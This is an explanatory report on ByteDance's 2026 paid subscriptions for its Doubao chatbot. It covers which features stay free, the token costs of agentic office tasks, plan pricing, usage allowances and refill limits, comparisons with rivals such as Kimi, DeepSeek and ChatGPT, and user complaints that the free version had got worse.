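Sales appear to have resumed by 19 October, when Kimi's *Membership Pricing and Plan Overview* listed prices for five new plans. Buyers still have to check whether they are eligible, so Moonshot may be limiting how many people can subscribe.

When Moonshot announced the pause in Kimi subscriptions, it said it would sell coding separately, according to The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push*. Instead, it included its coding tool in all the new plans except the cheapest of the five, as Kimi's *Membership Subscription Benefits* shows, so people who want to run long coding jobs must pay for a more expensive one.

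The shortage continued. On 26 October, Moonshot apologised for restricting use after it launched another model, K3.1 Pro, and restored up to a quarter of subscribers' monthly allowance, according to CNA's *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues*.

OpenAI had the same difficulty despite having far more computing power. It stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan on 11 September, when a new model raised demand, and said it would reopen the plan on 30 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 明日重开 200 美元档 ChatGPT-Pro 订阅*. Selling subscriptions commits a company to providing computing power for months, so it needs some in reserve before it launches a popular new model.

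### What was different for Doubao

Baidu's paid plan failed mainly because users had free alternatives, and dissatisfied Doubao users still had several in 2026. In late July, a month after Doubao's plans went on sale, DeepSeek, Qwen and Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao were all free for consumers and showed no sign of charging, according to TMTPost. Qwen's team had said at the end of 2025 that it was not considering charging. Any of the three could start charging if ByteDance's subscriptions do well. One Weibo user quoted by The Straits Times pointed to Baidu, which had "flopped miserably", and predicted trouble for Doubao's plans.

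Doubao's reputation was arguably a greater handicap than Ernie Bot's. It became popular partly through Douyin videos in which it entertained children or commented on someone's clothes. TMTPost argues that most users therefore think of it as free amusement, which makes it harder to sell as a tool for work.

Between Baidu's subscription and ByteDance's, the product changed more than the competition did. Baidu charged for a better model in an ordinary chatbot, so its offer lost most of its value once another company gave away an equally good model. ByteDance was selling long office tasks that cost several yuan each at list prices. A rival could offer those free too, but would have to pay for the computing every time.

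People had also shown that they wanted this kind of work done. Baidu struggled to find subscribers in 2024, while in 2026 Moonshot and OpenAI both had to turn subscribers away. However, most of the income from Moonshot's Kimi came from developers, and OpenAI's customers are mostly outside China, so neither case proves that hundreds of thousands of Doubao users would pay.

Doubao's large user base gave its subscriptions a better chance of success than Ernie Bot's, which an unusually large share of users would have had to buy before the income mattered to Baidu. Doubao could earn more from subscriptions than from shopping if just over one in every thousand monthly users subscribed.

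ByteDance was therefore in a stronger position than Baidu, but only as long as its rivals considered office tasks too expensive to give away. Alibaba and Tencent could afford to offer them for free for a while. If they did, Doubao's subscribers would have the same reason to cancel as Ernie Bot's had.

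## Deciding which features stay free

Almost everything people already did with Doubao stayed free, and ByteDance charged mainly for long office tasks. Free users can still run a few of those tasks on a cheaper model, while subscribers can run many more on a stronger one.

### The free and paid lists

According to the technology site 站长之家 (ChinaZ), ByteDance said in its statement of 3 June 2026 that search and questions, writing, image generation, and voice and video calls would stay free. Free users would also get limited access to the professional service. At launch, the company promised that these basic features would stay free forever, Global Times reported.

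Doubao's basic chat, web search and questions about pictures, web pages or attached files are free without limit, but image and video generation and voice calls come with a free allowance, according to 星岛头条's *豆包料6月底推专业版 年费最高5088元 承诺基础功能永久免费* (2026). *豆包专业版上线：不缩免费、不抬门槛，各取所需* (2026), a commentary friendly to ByteDance by the business outlet 极点商业, has the fullest list of free features, adding slides, spreadsheets, in-depth research and expert mode, a setting for harder questions.

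| Feature | Free version | Professional edition |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, search, questions about files and pictures | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Image and video generation | Within an allowance | Larger allowance |
| Expert mode | Within an allowance | Larger allowance |
| Office task mode | A limited number of tasks on Doubao 2.1 Turbo | Larger allowance, on Doubao 2.1 Pro |
| Scheduled tasks and length of text the model can handle | Lower limits | Higher limits |

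ByteDance seems to have changed its mind about charging for slides. In May, people close to Doubao said the paid features would centre on slides, data analysis and film production, as 刘 (2026) reported in *豆包为什么要急着“收割”用户？*. By the launch, basic slide-making was free. ByteDance was charging for a stronger model and more usage, so people could try most features before paying. The drawback is that ByteDance can reduce the free allowance without removing any free features.

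Video calls take far more computing than text chat, so cost alone doesn't explain which features stay free. ByteDance probably kept the calls free because ordinary users like them. It also promised visually impaired people a special offer on video calls, according to 杨 (2026), in *豆包正式推出专业版，连续包月 68 元起、最高 500 元*. Someone who relies on the camera to get around may use a lot of computing but have no interest in office software.

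ByteDance later moved office work to a separate product, Doubao Work, which still offered small, simple tasks for free on 12 November, according to IT之家's *豆包工作接入 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash、Kimi K3.1 Pro 等第三方模型，同步上线额度消耗倍率与限时优惠*.

### From an instruction to a finished file

In office task mode, a language model works out the goal and plans the steps, and the mode connects it to the user's computer, browser, files and "Skills" for particular kinds of work such as market research (林, 2026, *豆包专业版来了，Seed 2.1如何落到真实流程里？*).

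In a test published on 30 June, 每日经济新闻 (*National Business Daily*) asked Doubao for a report on China's embodied AI industry, which builds AI into robots and other machines. The report had to cover the market's size, the main companies, the technology and its uses. A job like this goes roughly as follows:

1. The model breaks the instruction into steps, such as finding market figures and comparing companies. A short chat answer needs little or no planning.
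2. It requests a search, a web page or a file, and the software adds the contents to the text the model is working from. Opening local files may need the user's permission. When Doubao sorted 327 images on the reporter's Mac, the reporter had to approve access twice.
3. It calls tools, for example to run a calculation or edit a document, then reads the result and decides what to do next.
4. It checks the draft against the sources and corrects it, or should. In another test, Doubao turned screenshots of its own subscription plans into a table that included services the screenshots didn't mention. It reopened the images and fixed the table only after the reporter told it to check.
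5. It delivers the file. The robotics report ran to more than 5,000 characters and took about three minutes. The paid version also supplied a link for editing it in Feishu, ByteDance's office software, which the free version did not.

Most of the extra computing comes from rereading the accumulated text at each step. Suppose a task starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and takes 15 steps, each of which adds 3,000 tokens of web pages, file contents and notes. The text is only 50,000 tokens long at the end, but the model has read far more than that along the way:

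15 × 5,000 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 14) = 390,000 tokens

If the model also writes 15,000 tokens, the task costs 2.79 yuan at Doubao 2.1 Pro's list price. Caching all the repeated text would reduce that to about 1.14 yuan. A chat answer with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 0.018 yuan on the same model, so the office task costs roughly 60 to 155 times as much.

Doubling a task from 15 steps to 30 would nearly quadruple the number of tokens the model reads, to about 1.46 million. Checking uses particularly many tokens because it comes late, when the model has the most text to reread.

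Some jobs run much longer than this example. At the launch of Doubao 2.1 Pro, Volcano Engine described a chip-design test in which the model worked for almost 18 hours, according to 环球网.

### Selling two versions of one product

Economists call it versioning when a company offers versions of different quality and lets customers choose according to how much they value the better one. The free version of Doubao has to satisfy people who only want to chat, but if it also satisfies every heavy user, nobody will subscribe.

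Companies sometimes create a cheaper version of a product by deliberately making the better one worse. In *Damaged Goods* (1996), the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee described a laser printer that IBM had slowed to half the speed of an almost identical, more expensive model. They showed that selling such a product can leave everyone better off, including the customers who buy it, because the company might otherwise sell only the expensive version.

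Doubao's limits on office tasks save ByteDance money, whereas IBM's slower printer was no cheaper to make. On Volcano Engine's price list, Doubao 2.1 Turbo costs half as much per token as 2.1 Pro, so an agent task that costs 4.20 yuan on Pro would cost 2.10 yuan on Turbo if it used the same number of tokens.

Even so, the free allowance has to be small. An office worker might need 12 tasks a month and value each at 10 yuan. If the free version covers two of them, the other ten are worth 100 yuan to her, so the 68-yuan plan is a good buy. If it covers six, the rest are worth only 60 yuan and she won't subscribe. ByteDance would then lose her fee and pay for four more free tasks.

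Free samples are expensive at Doubao's scale. If each of its 382.3 million monthly users in June had run one 2.10-yuan task, the total cost at list prices would have been about 800 million yuan. Running the entire app costs an estimated 990 million yuan a month. If only one in twenty users had run the task, the total would have been about 40 million yuan.

A stronger model gives people another reason to pay, but *National Business Daily*'s test found little difference between the free and paid versions. Both produced robotics reports of similar quality, and the free one presented the main companies in a table. For a lesson on photosynthesis, the paid version wrote clearer slides but left out pictures, while the free version included textbook diagrams and photographs. When the reporter repeated the request, the paid version added pictures and animations.

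The same request gave such different slides that one or two attempts can't show which model is better. But if the gap between the models is usually this small, subscribers are mainly paying for more tasks. 林 argues that the 500-yuan plan would be hard to justify if it offered only extra use.

### How the line suits Doubao's users

Doubao's users include students, office workers, homemakers and older people, and most use it lightly, according to 刘. They have little reason to pay for automated office work. In May, the news site bjnews.com.cn asked 25 people whether they would subscribe, and 20 said no, two said yes and three said it depended on the features. Nineteen of the 20 mainly used Doubao, mostly for things other than code, Global Times reported. The answers are unsurprising, though the sample was tiny and nobody could try office task mode yet.

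ByteDance said the existing free features and allowances were enough for most users' daily needs, according to 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*). Keeping them free is therefore unlikely to drive users away, but it's less clear who will subscribe. 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026) argues that ordinary users rarely need an agent to control their computer, while professionals often prefer foreign models or specialist tools.

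This objection probably underestimates the people in between, such as teachers who make slides or shopkeepers who keep accounts. They already know Doubao and may not want to learn a specialist tool. ByteDance needs only a small share of its users to be like them.

Students are a harder case because they have reports and presentations to prepare but not much money, so a strict limit could send them to a free rival. ByteDance planned to give verified university students a larger free allowance for six months and a discount.

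For many older people, the quality of ordinary answers matters much more than help with office tasks. HK01 described a debate on Weibo about older relatives who trusted Doubao's health advice over their own families'. *字节的流量逻辑，为何在豆包这里失效了* (Fortune China, 2026) describes a user who asked about an elderly relative's trembling hands and received a confident plan with no warning, although the trembling could be anything from a harmless tremor to Parkinson's disease. People who trust Doubao this much would be among the last to notice if its free answers got worse.

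### Complaints that the free version got worse

Some users believed this was already happening before they could buy a subscription. Li Si, a 20-year-old student who had used Doubao for more than a year, said in Sixth Tone's *Bot for Profit* that the chatbot now "forgets everything within 10 minutes" and had become painfully slow at processing data. Others made similar complaints online.

Many Chinese users expect a free product to get worse once its owner starts charging, because they have seen companies do this for years. Baidu's file-storage service, Baidu Netdisk, was notorious for slow downloads that pushed people towards paid membership, according to *豆包的辟谣，比收费更耐人寻味* (2026), a commentary on the portal ifeng.

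In a statement on 3 June, ByteDance said it was completely untrue that it would weaken basic features to sell memberships. It blamed marketing accounts posting nearly identical messages from the same source. According to the ifeng commentary, this wrongly lumped reasonable worries together with an organised campaign. Both could have existed at once, and a campaign wouldn't make Li's experience any less real.

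He Xin, a student and former ByteDance intern, told Sixth Tone that making a free product worse on purpose would be "like shooting themselves in the foot". The argument is sensible while Doubao has free rivals, but it would be weaker if they also started charging.

The complaints could have more innocent explanations. Busy servers can slow down replies, and an update can improve some answers while making others worse. Doubao had also recently started adding warnings to answers on medicine, law and investment, according to Fortune's Chinese edition. One user quoted by 凤凰网财经 joked that Doubao had changed from a mischievous girl into a school disciplinarian, but a more cautious chatbot may give better advice even if it is less fun.

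To find out whether the free version had declined, a tester would need to run the same questions on free accounts before and after the change, repeating each one many times because the answers vary. The tester would also need to record how quickly Doubao replied and how much of a long conversation it retained. Running the same questions on paid accounts would show whether any decline affected only free users.

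It would be harder to prove that ByteDance made the free version worse in order to sell subscriptions, because a change such as shortening the chatbot's memory also saves computing power. Internal instructions would be the best evidence. It would also be suspicious if free accounts slowed down even when the servers had plenty of spare capacity.

No evidence of this kind appears to be public. *National Business Daily*'s comparison is slight evidence against the accusation because the free version did well, but it tested office tasks rather than long chats and had no earlier results as a baseline. The complaints are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show that ByteDance degraded Doubao on purpose.

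ByteDance said existing features would remain free and unchanged, but this promise is hard to test because the company gave no minimum speed, memory or accuracy for them. A company could make such a promise more credible by publishing the limits on free use and giving notice before changing them.

### The 5-terabyte storage limit

The clearest reduction in the free service was in file storage. On 30 June, six days after the subscriptions went on sale, Doubao's user agreement had a new clause giving ordinary users a certain amount of free cloud storage and the option to buy more. The free limit was 5 terabytes, according to 快科技's *普通用户5TB封顶！豆包上线付费云存储扩容服务* (2026), which got the figure from Doubao's automated customer service. ByteDance had not yet published prices for extra space.

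ByteDance had previously advertised the storage as almost unlimited. A Doubao representative said that the unlimited offer had been a promotion and was over, according to the technology site ITBear. Even if it was a promotion, people who had started using the storage because of the advertisement now had less of it.

Very few people will run out of space, because 5 terabytes can hold more than a million photographs of 4 megabytes each. But the change shows that ByteDance can keep a feature free while limiting how much of it people can use, and it could lower the limit later. Its video-editing app CapCut no longer gives newly created cloud spaces any free storage, according to CapCut's *Adjustment of Free Quota for Cloud Storage* (2026).

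### DeepSeek's limits in November

DeepSeek restricted its free chatbot in November 2026, even though it had no consumer subscription to sell. Users noticed the new limits on 15 November, and 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek應用及網頁端據報因算力不足，針對長對話功能實施限額* (2026) reported them the next day. Users could no longer continue long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days. DeepSeek also cut the maximum length of a single message to about 40,000 characters and introduced a daily limit on use.

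DeepSeek blamed the limits on a shortage of computing power in on-screen messages. That is plausible, as the chatbot and developer service had suffered eight outages since October. DeepSeek made no separate announcement and did not say how large the daily allowance was or how long the limits would last. Users could still read their old conversations, according to unwire.hk's *傳 DeepSeek 算力告急限流 對話閒置7日不再支援 另設每日限額 易彈繁忙* (2026).

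The limits were especially hard on people who used DeepSeek as a companion, some of whom had kept one conversation going since January. DeepSeek's rating in Xiaomi's app store fell to 2.6 out of five, and one reviewer demanded her "husband" back, according to City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill*. A conversation of a thousand turns can take a lot of computing, even if it isn't office work.

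Developers who paid for DeepSeek's models by the token had separate rules, and OhmyNews reported that the company was concentrating its computing power on them. DeepSeek may also be preparing to charge consumers. CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026) reported that developers had found signs of a possible subscription in the code of DeepSeek's online service. A company can have a real shortage of computing power and also plan to charge, so its motives are difficult to judge from outside.

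DeepSeek's users could at least see that they had reached a limit, while Li could only guess why Doubao kept forgetting things. But ByteDance has made a bigger commitment by promising unlimited basic chat. If it runs short of chips, it will have to slow down free users, restrict their longest conversations or give paying customers less.

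## Setting the prices and usage limits

All three Doubao plans run on the same model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, and differ mainly in how much computing-heavy work they include. ByteDance published exact prices but described the usage allowances only as multiples. Customers could therefore work out which plan was cheapest per unit of use, but not how much use a unit represented.

### What the plans include

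The standard plan includes at least five times the free allowance for features such as expert mode and office task mode, according to 证券时报. The enhanced plan includes four times the standard allowance, and the premium plan includes ten times. The last two columns of the table show the monthly price per standard allowance.

| Plan | Price per month (yuan) | Price per year (yuan) | Allowance | One standard allowance, paying monthly (yuan) | One standard allowance, paying yearly (yuan) |
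|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68 | 688 | At least 5 × free | 68 | 57.3 |
| Enhanced | 200 | 2,048 | 4 × standard | 50 | 42.7 |
| Premium | 500 | 5,088 | 10 × standard | 50 | 42.4 |

Each allowance costs about a quarter less on the enhanced plan than on the standard plan. The premium plan gives no further discount to people who pay monthly, and less than 1 per cent to those who pay yearly.

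Upgrading from enhanced to premium is a slightly worse deal than upgrading from standard to enhanced. It adds six allowances for 300 yuan, or 50 yuan each, while the earlier upgrade adds three for 132 yuan, or 44 yuan each. ByteDance may have had a good reason not to offer a bulk discount, since people who buy ten allowances probably use most of them, while many standard subscribers will leave part of theirs unused.

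The 200-yuan and 500-yuan plans cost the same per unit of use. Huxiu suggests that the 500-yuan plan is meant to make the 200-yuan plan look like good value, and it may have that effect on someone who only glances at the three prices.

Paying yearly instead of monthly saves 128 yuan a year on the standard plan, 352 on the enhanced plan and 912 on the premium plan. On all three, the yearly price is just over ten monthly payments, so subscribers save money only if they stay at least eleven months. The average American subscription to an AI service lasts seven months, according to PNC Bank data in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. A Doubao subscriber who paid monthly for the standard plan and left after seven months would have paid 476 yuan, 212 less than the yearly price.

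The American average probably includes subscriptions that are still running, so it understates how long people stay subscribed. Even so, a yearly plan is risky for customers when a product is changing as quickly as Doubao.

### The student discount

Verified university students pay 38 yuan a month for the standard plan, 44 per cent less than the normal price. The discount lasts up to six months, according to 凤凰网财经, so a student can save at most 180 yuan.

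Price discrimination means charging different groups different prices for the same thing. Cutting the price to 38 yuan for everyone would be much more expensive for ByteDance, because it would need 79 per cent more subscribers to earn the same income and would have to supply computing power to all of them.

The student offer costs 38 yuan per standard allowance, which is also cheaper than the premium plan's rate. Four student subscriptions would cost 152 yuan and include as much use as one enhanced plan at 200 yuan. Without identity checks, people would therefore have a reason to open several accounts.

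On 26 June, ByteDance announced that users of its Doubao AI phone would also get a free allowance on the professional edition until the end of the year, TMTPost reports.

### How the prices compare with rivals'

AI subscription prices change often, so this table includes dates. The yuan equivalents for ChatGPT come from a price chart Huxiu published in June 2026.

| Chatbot | Monthly price | When it applied |
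|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 68, 200 or 500 yuan | From June 2026 |
| Kimi | 49, 99, 199 or 699 yuan | From September 2025; new plans by October 2026 |
| Zhipu's Qingyan | From 19 yuan | At launch in September 2024 |
| Baidu's Ernie Bot | 59.9 yuan, or 49.9 with automatic renewal | November 2023 to April 2025 |
| ChatGPT | $8, $20, $100 or $200 (about 55, 137, 685 or 1,370 yuan) | June 2026 |

ChatGPT Pro has a $100 tier and a $200 tier. CBS News gave the price as $100 in April, but OpenAI was still offering the $200 tier in September.

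Doubao's cheapest plan costs more than those of its Chinese rivals. It was 19 yuan above Kimi's, and Huxiu put the basic memberships of Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, at 30 to 60 yuan. Doubao's and Kimi's plans at around 200 yuan cost almost the same. One user quoted by Huxiu thought Kimi was the better buy because it could use live financial and company data and run ten complex tasks at once.

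Some people complained online that Doubao was "more expensive than ChatGPT". Doubao's cheapest paid plan does cost more than ChatGPT Go, which costs about 55 yuan and carries advertisements. So Huxiu was wrong to conclude that Doubao's starting price was lower than those of the main foreign products. Doubao is cheaper at the higher tiers, where its standard plan costs half as much as ChatGPT Plus. But OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so most Doubao users can't easily switch to it.

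Doubao's price advantage over Claude looks much bigger per token than by subscription. According to 凤凰网财经, Volcano Engine says Doubao 2.1 Pro costs nearly 80 per cent less to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Doubao's standard plan costs about half as much as a $20 Claude subscription. Either Doubao subscribers get a much larger allowance than Claude subscribers, or they receive less of the saving than businesses that pay by the token. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the size of the allowance.

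ByteDance's prices may also influence its rivals. Analysts at the investment bank Nomura wrote that the plans had "significant implications for the entire AI chatbot market in China", according to The Star's *ByteDance’s AI subscription gamble* (2026). Rivals that start charging can set their prices below ByteDance's. The investor Guo Tao, quoted by TMTPost, warned that Chinese companies could easily slide into a price war over memberships.

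### What Chinese users say they would pay

Huxiu argued that 68 yuan was too much because Chinese users would accept an average of only 48.3 yuan a month. The figure comes from a survey of 1,800 Chinese users by the American bank Citi, according to *The Bill Drops* (2026) in the newsletter China AI Dispatch. In the survey, 45 per cent of respondents were willing to pay for advanced AI features.

Citi's *AI Transition* (2026), which appears to summarise the same research, described the use of AI chatbots in China as broad but shallow, and heavy users as a sign of faster and deeper adoption. It was published on 17 April, so people answered the survey before ByteDance had announced its plans and more than two months before they could try office task mode.

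It isn't clear whose answers went into the 48.3 yuan average. If it covers only the 45 per cent who were willing to pay, the average across everyone surveyed is about 22 yuan. If it covers everyone and counts the unwilling as zero, the average among the willing is about 107 yuan. A price of 68 yuan looks expensive on the first reading and cheap on the second. China AI Dispatch also calls 48.3 yuan both an average and a median, which are rarely the same for prices.

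Even a reliable average would be a poor guide to the best price, because ByteDance needs to know how many people would pay at least 68 yuan. If every user would pay at most 48.3 yuan, nobody would subscribe at that price. If one in ten would pay up to 200 yuan and the rest up to about 31, the average would be the same, but 10 per cent would subscribe.

If ByteDance lowered the price to 48 yuan, it would need 42 per cent more subscribers to earn as much, and it would have to provide computing power for all of them.

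Surveys are probably better at showing how people react to a change in a price they already pay. Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission surveyed 1,079 AI users in May 2026 and found that 76.3 per cent of subscribers would stay if their main AI tool became 10 per cent more expensive, according to 聯合新聞網. The headline presented this as a sign that people would tolerate higher prices, but the seller's income would fall by 16 per cent:

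1.10 × 0.763 = 0.839

The seller would also save the cost of serving the customers who left. On these figures, the increase would raise profit only if serving a subscriber cost more than about 68 per cent of the original price. People may say they would leave more often than they actually do, and most of those surveyed used ChatGPT or Gemini, so the figures may not hold for Doubao. They still suggest that a seller should be careful about raising prices once people have subscribed.

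### Why a flat fee needs a limit

A few heavy users can make a flat fee unprofitable. Suppose 100 people each pay 68 yuan a month for unlimited office tasks, and each task costs 4.20 yuan at Volcano Engine's list prices. If 90 of them run six tasks a month and ten run 150, the tasks cost 8,568 yuan, while the fees bring in 6,800 yuan.

- Fees: 100 × 68 = 6,800 yuan
- Light users' tasks: 90 × 6 × 4.20 = 2,268 yuan
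- Heavy users' tasks: 10 × 150 × 4.20 = 6,300 yuan
- Loss: 1,768 yuan

The ten heavy users account for nearly three quarters of the cost. A limit of 40 tasks a month would bring the total cost down to 3,948 yuan without affecting the other 90 people. ByteDance's own costs are presumably below its list prices, so it could afford heavier use than this, but it would still lose money if a few people used the chatbot heavily enough.

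Raising the price is less reliable. The company in this example would need to charge 86 yuan to break even, but light users have the least reason to pay more. If 30 of them left, the remaining 70 subscribers would cost 7,812 yuan to serve, and the break-even price would rise to 112 yuan. More light users might then leave, pushing it up again. Economists use the term adverse selection for this process, in which an offer increasingly attracts the customers who cost the most.

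Altman said in a post on X that OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, despite its high price, because people used the plan much more than expected. Cheng Zi dates the post to June 2025, but Altman published it in early January that year, about a month after the plan went on sale. His remark therefore covers only the first few weeks of subscribers, who were probably unusually enthusiastic, and doesn't prove that the plan still loses money.

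Spending on AI is similarly uneven. In August 2026, the top 1 per cent of paying American consumers spent an average of $903 a month on AI and accounted for almost a fifth of the total, while the median was $25. The figures come from the research firm YipitData and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as reported in Qazinform's *How much do people spend on AI every month*. Spending doesn't directly measure computing use, but a company that charged both groups the same flat fee would have good reason to worry about the cost of serving its heaviest users.

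Usage limits also help a company ration scarce computing power. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI originally introduced subscriptions to keep the site usable rather than to raise revenue, according to KIOS's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026).

### Flat fees, allowances and payment per token

The main ways of charging divide the uncertainty differently between the user and the seller.

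| Way of charging | What the user knows in advance | What the seller risks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, unlimited use | The bill, and that work won't stop halfway | A few people can cost far more than they pay |
| Flat fee with an allowance | The bill, but perhaps not whether a large job will fit | Costs have a ceiling, but people may leave when they reach the limit |
| Flat fee, allowance and paid extras | The minimum bill | Costs are mostly safe, but unexpected charges cause complaints |
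| Payment per token | The price of a token, but not of a finished job | Income rises with use, but cautious people may use the service less |

Charging per token is the safest option for the seller. Tian Feng, who founded a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, told 凤凰网财经 that every token used by Volcano Engine's business customers brings in money, while ByteDance bears the whole cost of serving free users.

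Paying per token is inconvenient for someone making slides because nobody knows in advance how many steps the model will need, and the cost rises faster than the number of steps. Unlike a company running thousands of tasks, a teacher paying for it herself can't average out the unexpectedly expensive ones.

Many people will pay more for a predictable bill. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that members of American health clubs who paid more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. Each visit cost them over $17, although they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. The members probably overestimated how often they would exercise. Someone who subscribes to Doubao planning to automate all her paperwork could make the same mistake, and the money she paid for her unused allowance would help cover the cost of heavier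 users.

In *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin examined how best to price language models. In their mathematical model, each token costs the seller money, and users differ in their tasks and in how much errors matter to them. The seller earns most by offering a choice of two-part tariffs, which combine a fixed fee with a price for use.

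For example, a company could charge 30 yuan a month plus 4 yuan a task. Someone who ran six tasks would pay 54 yuan and someone who ran 150 would pay 630, enough to cover the list-price cost of serving each of them. However, the result assumes that the company has no competitors. Doubao's free rivals limit what ByteDance can charge and make any extra fee riskier.

Doubao's plans at launch were a simpler version of this arrangement. Subscribers pay nothing extra for tasks within their allowance, but once they use it up, they have to wait or move to a larger plan. This protects them from unexpected bills and limits ByteDance's costs, but someone who needs one more report before a deadline has no cheap way to get it.

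Qazinform reports that 84 per cent of 44 popular AI products on the web offered subscriptions and 64 per cent charged for use or extra credits. At least 48 per cent therefore did both.

The choice between a flat fee and per-token pricing also affects how much work the seller wants the model to do. A company that charges a flat fee saves money if the model checks its draft once instead of three times, while one that charges per token earns more if the model's answers are longer than necessary. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis, Okati and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers usually can't verify how many tokens a model used, so a dishonest provider could overstate the number. The paper proposes charging by the character instead, because customers can count the characters in an answer themselves.

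That solution would be harder to apply to office tasks, where most of the computing goes into text the user never sees. Doubao subscribers have the same difficulty checking how much of their allowance a task has used.

### How the allowance refills

Doubao's allowance for office tasks refills during the month. ByteDance doesn't appear to have published a schedule, but one early subscriber to the standard plan told TMTPost that her allowance for the current period covered only a few tables and took several hours to refill.

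Short refill periods help a company avoid overloading its servers. If every subscriber received a month's allowance at once, many might use it in the same busy week. Volcano Engine's Tan Dai said in June that use of Doubao used to peak at weekends and on holidays but now peaks almost entirely on working days, according to 证券时报. ByteDance can't save unused weekend computing capacity for working days, so it has to limit use at the busiest times.

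An allowance that refills every few hours is less useful to a subscriber than its monthly total makes it seem. Suppose a plan allowed three tasks every five hours. A subscriber would have to use it day and night to get all 432 tasks in a 30-day month. An office worker who could use two periods a day for 22 days would get 132. She could do only six on the day before a deadline, even if she had done none all week.

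Some companies combine several limits. Alibaba Cloud's coding plan has separate limits for every five hours, every week and every month, according to an answer to *阿里云百炼Coding Plan 额度用完了怎么办?* (上云就上阿狸云, 2026), a question on the company's developer forum. Once customers reach any of these limits, the service refuses further requests instead of charging by use, so a program left running overnight may stop but can't add to the bill.

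A five-hour usage limit can be misleading if the plan also has a weekly limit. In *I am a paid user of Google AI Pro*, Harry_Leung complained that Google's coding tool had locked him out for seven days, although his plan refilled every five hours. According to the reply, the five-hour refill no longer helps once a subscriber has used up the week's allowance. Doubao subscribers would need to know about any similar weekly limit before planning a week's work.

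### What "five times" leaves out

ByteDance describes the standard plan's limit as a multiple of the free version's, which is informative only if people know the free limit. The standard plan allows at least ten office tasks a day if the free version allows two a day, but may allow only ten a week if the free version allows two a week.

The free and paid plans use different models, which also makes their allowances hard to compare. If ByteDance measures the allowance in tasks, the standard plan includes five times as many as the free plan. If it measures computing cost, the standard plan covers only two and a half times as many tasks of equal length, because the paid model costs twice as much per token. ByteDance later published consumption multipliers for the models in Doubao Work, but people who subscribed in June did not have them.

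ByteDance can also change the free allowance. If it halved both the free and standard allowances, the standard one would still be five times as large. If it halved only the free allowance, standard subscribers would have ten times as much as free users without getting any more tasks.

However, ByteDance would risk losing users if it cut the free allowance to make the paid plans look better. In the Taiwanese survey, 76.7 per cent of free users said they would switch to another free tool if theirs became slower or more limited, while only 15.5 per cent said they would pay to upgrade.

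Companies have reasons for being vague about usage limits. In *Rubymine and Junie*, a thread on the support site of the software company JetBrains, a customer complained that light use had exhausted a paid allowance in six days. JetBrains replied that it gave only a general indication of the limits because its AI models differed in ability and price. It was also still adjusting how quickly tasks used up the allowance, and promised more detail once it had better data. A company launching a new kind of product may not know what a typical task costs, and may regret committing to a published figure too early.

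A company can still publish numerical limits, as OpenAI has done. KIOS reported in June that free ChatGPT users could send 10 messages every five hours to the default model, while Plus subscribers could send up to 1,280 a day. The free limit equals 48 a day, so Plus offered about 27 times as many. Messages are a reasonable unit for chat but a poor one for office work, because a user may request a synonym in one message and a market report in the next.

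Alibaba Cloud measured usage in requests to the model. Its Lite coding plan allowed 18,000 a month and its Pro plan 90,000. Customers could estimate how many jobs a plan would cover, but they first had to work out how many requests a job needed. At 15 requests a job, Lite would cover 1,200 jobs a month.

On 30 July 2026, Zhipu introduced new versions of its coding plan with credits that customers use up according to the tokens they consume, which is closer to the actual cost. Zhipu said in its *老用户权益说明* (2026) that the change would make allowances more transparent and predictable. Existing subscribers kept their old terms, and their weekend use counted at the off-peak rate.

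Credits make it easier to see where an allowance went, but most people don't know how many tokens a presentation needs. Examples of ordinary tasks would help Doubao's users more, such as how many 20-page presentations a standard subscriber can make before having to wait, and how long the wait would be.

Until ByteDance publishes something like that, a cautious buyer can test the free version with a typical task. Someone who finishes two reports before reaching the free limit could expect to finish five to ten on the standard plan, depending on how ByteDance measures use, if both limits reset equally often.

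## Announcing the charge and answering users

Doubao's users learned the subscription prices on 4 May 2026, thirty days before ByteDance told them which features would stay free and seven weeks before they could subscribe. Many people objected and some said they would leave, but public figures don't show that the announcement reduced the number of users.

### Five messages in seven weeks

ByteDance made no announcement on 4 May about the new text on Doubao's App Store page. People noticed the change and spread the news. Weibo marked the topic "explosive" as it reached the top of the trending list, Global Times reported.

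The page promised "more value-added services" but did not explain how the plans differed, as 字母榜精选 pointed out two days later in *DouBao charges fees, don't fall into Grok's trap*. In its reply to reporters, ByteDance added only that the free service would continue. Caixin's *ByteDance Plans Subscriptions for AI Chatbot Doubao* (2026) described the free version as enough for users' "simple needs", but that phrase does not make clear whether a student's slides for a class presentation would count.

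| Date | Channel | What users learned | What they still didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | App Store page | Names and prices of three plans | What the plans included |
| 4 May | Reply to reporters | Free service would continue, and ByteDance was still testing the details | Which features would stay free |
| 3 June | Doubao's WeChat account | The main free features, and the kinds of work the professional edition was for | How much professional work they could do free |
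| 23 June | Tan Dai at a Volcano Engine conference | Doubao would "remain free", and an office task mode was coming | The same |
| 24 June | Launch | What each plan included, as a multiple of a smaller allowance | The size of the free allowance |

ByteDance may have put the prices in the store to see how people would react, or one team may have published them before another was ready to explain them. The text was probably not a technical error, since it said the plans were meant to serve professional users better. But 36Kr reported that the apps still needed about a month of work.

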